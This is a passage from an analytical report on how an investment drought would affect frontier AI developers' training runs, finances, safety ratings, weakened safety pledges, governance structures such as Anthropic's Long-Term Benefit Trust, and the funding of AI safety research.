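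In a drought, a developer could keep scaling up its final training runs for a while by giving them a larger share of its development compute. Suppose a lab's stock of chips stops growing when its final run uses 10% of its development compute, the share that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024. Raising that share to 50% would allow a run five times as large, which matches one year of normal growth. The lab could not do this again the next year, and it would have to give up almost half of its other development work.

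This is another reason to expect developers to delay the larger run before they delay the next one. A developer in a full capital freeze could still look healthy by releasing one impressive model in 2027, then have nothing bigger to release in 2028.

Some writers expect training runs to grow more slowly even if money remains available. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now. A comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* expects the largest training systems to use about 2 gigawatts in 2028, rather than the 5 gigawatts implied by the trend since 2022. It expects them to reach 5 gigawatts by 2030 if AI is not in a bubble.

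If the comment is right, the larger run would need less new capacity than the trend implies, and more developers could afford it during a drought. Epoch AI's more optimistic view depends on whether labs can use a growing share of their chips for one run. The comment is mainly about how quickly companies can build large enough training systems. Both describe a gradual slowdown, so they offer little evidence of how a lab would behave if its funding stopped suddenly.

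### Developers outside the six

Chinese developers could narrow the gap if the American frontier slowed down. Alibaba pays for its Qwen models mainly from its online shopping and cloud computing businesses. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. But it is not fully protected from a drought, since its free cash flow was about minus $3 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and it raised $3.2 billion that September by selling convertible notes. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early models, so DeepSeek could start without outside investors.

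These budgets are small by American standards. Alibaba's three-year promise is less than Anthropic's scheduled computing payments for 2027 alone. American export controls also restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, so Chinese developers might be unable to buy many of a failing American lab's chips. They would probably gain more from customers looking for cheaper models, since Alibaba and DeepSeek let people download many of theirs for free. Peterson calls such open models the "elephant in the room" for companies that sell access to closed ones. In a freeze with falling revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic might permanently lose some of their customers' spending.

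## Whether safety-focused developers would be the most exposed

Figures for late 2026 only partly support the worry that an investment drought would drive out the developers that take safety most seriously and leave the field to richer, less careful firms. Anthropic, which outside experts grade highest on safety, has far more money to fall back on than OpenAI or xAI, and xAI has the lowest grade of the large American developers. Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, is more exposed. A drought might also weaken safety commitments and safety research at the companies that survived.

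### What "safety-focused" can mean

People call a developer safety-focused because of its stated mission, its legal structure, the commitments it has published or the ratings outsiders give it.

A stated mission is the weakest evidence that a developer is safety-focused, because any developer can state one. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It also plans to advance its AI's capabilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stays ahead. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

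Legal structure is somewhat harder to change. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but xAI was one too until it gave up the status in 2024.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. These commitments are more specific than a company's mission, but the company can usually rewrite them.

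The most detailed outside safety rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies through June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades for each area and then across areas, counting an A+ as 4.3 points and an F as zero.

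| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | F |

The institute did not grade Microsoft or SSI. It acknowledges it cannot check the companies' claims and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. A company that discloses little, such as xAI, which did not answer the survey, may therefore get a lower grade than its practices deserve. Anthropic's largest lead over OpenAI is in governance. The two have the same poor grade for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

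Critics dispute whether even Anthropic is safety-focused. The institute's reviewers objected to "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which many safety researchers consider especially dangerous. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

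### Testing the argument

The argument that a drought would remove the careful developers first depends on four claims:

1. The most careful developers live on investors' money.
2. Without that money, they would have to stop frontier training.
3. Richer firms would continue.
4. Those richer firms are less careful.

The claim about investors' money describes OpenAI well but Anthropic only partly. Investors supplied most of Anthropic's reserve, but they cannot take it back in a drought.

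That reserve would probably carry Anthropic through a two-year freeze, while OpenAI would probably run out of money. But SpaceX might also have to stop training xAI's models if its revenue fell. The argument leaves out this possibility, in which a careless developer would be among the first to stop training.

Google and Meta would very likely continue, and Microsoft could if it chose to.

Whether the richer firms are less careful depends on the firm. Google DeepMind's score is 0.27 points below OpenAI's. That gap is less than one step on the grading scale, and too small to mean much when seven people are grading partly by judgment. Meta's score is about a full grade below OpenAI's.

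Averaging the scores of the five graded developers that would still be training shows how much depends on which developers drop out.

| Who drops out | Average score of the rest | Lowest score left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.78 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI, as in a full capital freeze | 1.66 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI and xAI, as in a freeze with falling revenue | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, as the argument predicts | 1.33 | 0.65 |

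In the most severe drought, the average would rise because xAI's low score would drop out along with OpenAI's. The averages are only a rough guide, because the index grades practices and does not estimate the chance of a disaster. One careless developer with the best model could also matter more than the average of all the others.

The argument would be stronger for a later or longer drought. If Anthropic lost half its customers' spending, it could run out of money by the end of the decade. By then, SpaceX might be relying on revenue from its satellites. This would match the last row of the table, but several things would have to go wrong for Anthropic first.

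### Safe Superintelligence

SSI fits the argument much better than Anthropic does. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI had no product or revenue in July 2026. Nvidia had just made an investment that SSI called "substantial" and said would increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI has raised $7 billion in total and that Nvidia has invested about $5 billion. It is unclear whether the total includes Nvidia's investment, but it probably includes most of it, since SSI had raised about $3 billion by mid-2025. Nvidia is likely to get much of its money back through chip sales.

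SSI does not publish what it spends. If it still had the whole $7 billion, it could spend $3.5 billion a year for two years, about one-eighth of what a leading lab spends on development compute. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent around 200,000 chips year-round. That would be enough for serious research and perhaps a large training run, but SSI could not repeat such a run without new investors.

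SSI could survive for a long time if it stopped scaling up. It has just over 50 employees. Even if each cost $2 million a year in cash, the payroll would be about $100 million a year, and $7 billion would cover that for decades. A drought would therefore be more likely to end SSI's chances of building a frontier model than to close the company, unless it has signed large computing contracts it cannot cancel.

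SSI has no customers, so it depends entirely on its investors, and a fall in customer spending would not hurt it directly. SSI says its business model protects its work from "short-term commercial pressures", but Globes reports that some of its investors are already pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. The investor Gavin Baker said in August that SSI would launch its first model within about a week, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

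Two of SSI's investors, Alphabet and Nvidia, are also its suppliers. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that both had bought shares and that Google was selling SSI access to its chips. They could keep SSI going cheaply. Another $3 billion, just under a tenth of SSI's last known valuation of $32 billion, would be less than Alphabet's operations generate in a week. A larger company could also buy SSI. It reportedly refused an offer from Meta in 2025, but might find it harder to refuse one if nobody else was offering money.

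Losing SSI would not immediately change who leads the field, because it has never released a model. Its claim to be safer is also untested. Experts quoted by Globes think SSI may have found a way for a model to keep learning after training, but are not sure it has made a safer one.

### Commitments that cost money

A developer that survives a drought might still become less careful. Safety testing can delay a release, and a company may lose business by refusing to sell its models for certain uses. Delays and lost business are easier to bear when money is plentiful.

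The direct cost of a delay is usually small. If OpenAI held back a model for two months of extra testing and its revenue was 10% below the third-quarter rate during that time, it would lose about $0.7 billion in revenue, or four days of its late-2026 cash burn.

The indirect cost could be much larger. If the delay came just before a $20 billion share sale and lowered the price by 10%, the same shares would bring in $2 billion less. A company that had almost run out of money might need an impressive release to attract any investors, which would give it the strongest reason to cut its testing short. This is conjecture, because no frontier developer has yet come that close to running out.

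There is better evidence that competition weakens commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Some companies' promises now depend on what rivals do. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the institute's summary, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says the companies have backed away from releasing new systems only with adequate safety measures.

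Anthropic had made the strongest promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, withdrew that commitment. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change.

Investors were eager to fund Anthropic when it changed its policy, and Google and Meta earned enormous sums from advertising, but having money did not make these companies keep their pledges. A drought could reduce the pressure if rivals were also slowing down, but it could increase the pressure on a company that needed sales to survive.

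Anthropic also kept a commitment when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and it lost a contract worth up to $200 million as a result. That is only about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter, but the wider effects may cost more. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and says customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protections in their contracts. It is impossible to know whether Anthropic would have refused if the contract had been worth a third of its revenue.

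Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. A board that accepted this would find it hard to justify pausing that work in a drought, when the company would be least able to recover from falling behind.

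New laws could stop safety commitments from weakening further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a lasting alternative. Since then, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would create a federal regulator to test advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release.

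Laws requiring safety tests would apply to every company, so none could gain an advantage by skipping the tests. But a slow approval process would hurt a company with little cash more than it would hurt Google.

### What Anthropic's Trust could block

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep commercial pressure from overriding the company's public purpose. As Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the law gives the public no way to hold a public benefit corporation's directors to account. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, are supposed to supply that accountability.

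The Trust's main power is to choose and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. They would also receive advance notice of certain major decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors chosen by the Trust will make up a majority of the board, and the Trust can generally remove them.

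The trustees cannot directly veto a model release, cuts to a safety team or changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. They could only replace directors who allowed such a decision and hope that the new ones reversed it. That might take too long to stop a release planned for next week.

The Trust also does not vote on most shareholder questions. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on those, so new investors could not force a change on the founders by buying shares, even at a very low price. But if Anthropic were desperate for money, an investor could demand weaker safety rules in return for funding, and the founders might agree.

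Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In a drought, most of them would have a great deal of personal wealth tied to Anthropic's share price, while the trustees would have none. If the company's survival conflicted with safety, those with the most to lose financially would make the final decision. He also considers the Trust a good governance body, but not one designed specifically for AI safety. No public case has yet tested whether the Trust would oppose the founders.

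### Safety research paid for with shares

Universities and nonprofits do some AI safety research, partly with money from people who made fortunes in technology. That funding could shrink in an investment drought even if every developer kept its own safety staff.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company after its reorganization in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation announced that it would spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI, so only part of that money would go to safety research. If OpenAI's shares lost half their October 2025 value, the stake would still be worth about $65 billion, well above the $25 billion promised. The greater difficulty would be selling shares when few investors wanted them, and the Foundation might have to postpone grants or accept a large discount.

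Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff are exposed in a similar way. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees have pledged shares that the company will match. If an employee donates 10,000 shares and Anthropic adds another 10,000, the gift is worth $1.66 million at the listing price of $83, but $830,000 if the price halves before the charity sells. Money from shares that a charity has already sold would be safe. There is no public figure for how much of these donations will go to AI safety.

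AI safety research has lost a major funder before. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became one within a year, but its grants stopped almost overnight when FTX collapsed because of fraud in November 2022. Some researchers never received grants that it had promised them. A fall in AI share prices would probably do less damage, since donors would still have some money, but it could affect several of them at once. Coefficient Giving, long one of the field's largest funders, draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which depends partly on technology shares.

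Government research would be less affected. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is funded by taxpayers.

### Whether a drought would gain time

Some people who worry about advanced AI might welcome a drought, because if every developer trained more slowly, researchers would have more time to learn how to control the next generation of models. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support a slowdown, but only if their rivals joined in. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company has promised to go first. A drought could slow several developers at once without any agreement between them.

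An investment drought would slow some developers more than others. The richest might keep advancing while others waited. Developers would also keep finding more efficient training methods, perhaps faster than before, because they could no longer solve problems by buying more chips.

Some of the time gained might also be lost afterward. Chips improve so quickly that if developers stopped buying them for two years and then returned to their old budgets, each dollar would buy about 2.2 times as much computing power, and the frontier could then advance quickly.

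The usefulness of the delay would depend on what happened to safety research in the meantime. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, so a shortage of chips could slow safety work along with the rest. If managers gave the remaining chips to whatever brought in revenue, safety experiments might suffer more. If customers left and chips stood idle, safety researchers could have more computing power than they do now. It isn't possible to tell from the finances alone which would happen.

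Google's safety researchers have the most secure funding of any large group in the field, because advertising and cloud computing pay for their salaries and chips. Google could also hire some of OpenAI's safety staff if OpenAI failed. But a company with secure funding may not spend it on safety, as Meta's failing grade for existential safety suggests. Secure funding also does not give researchers the authority to stop a dangerous release. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop one without its executives' approval.
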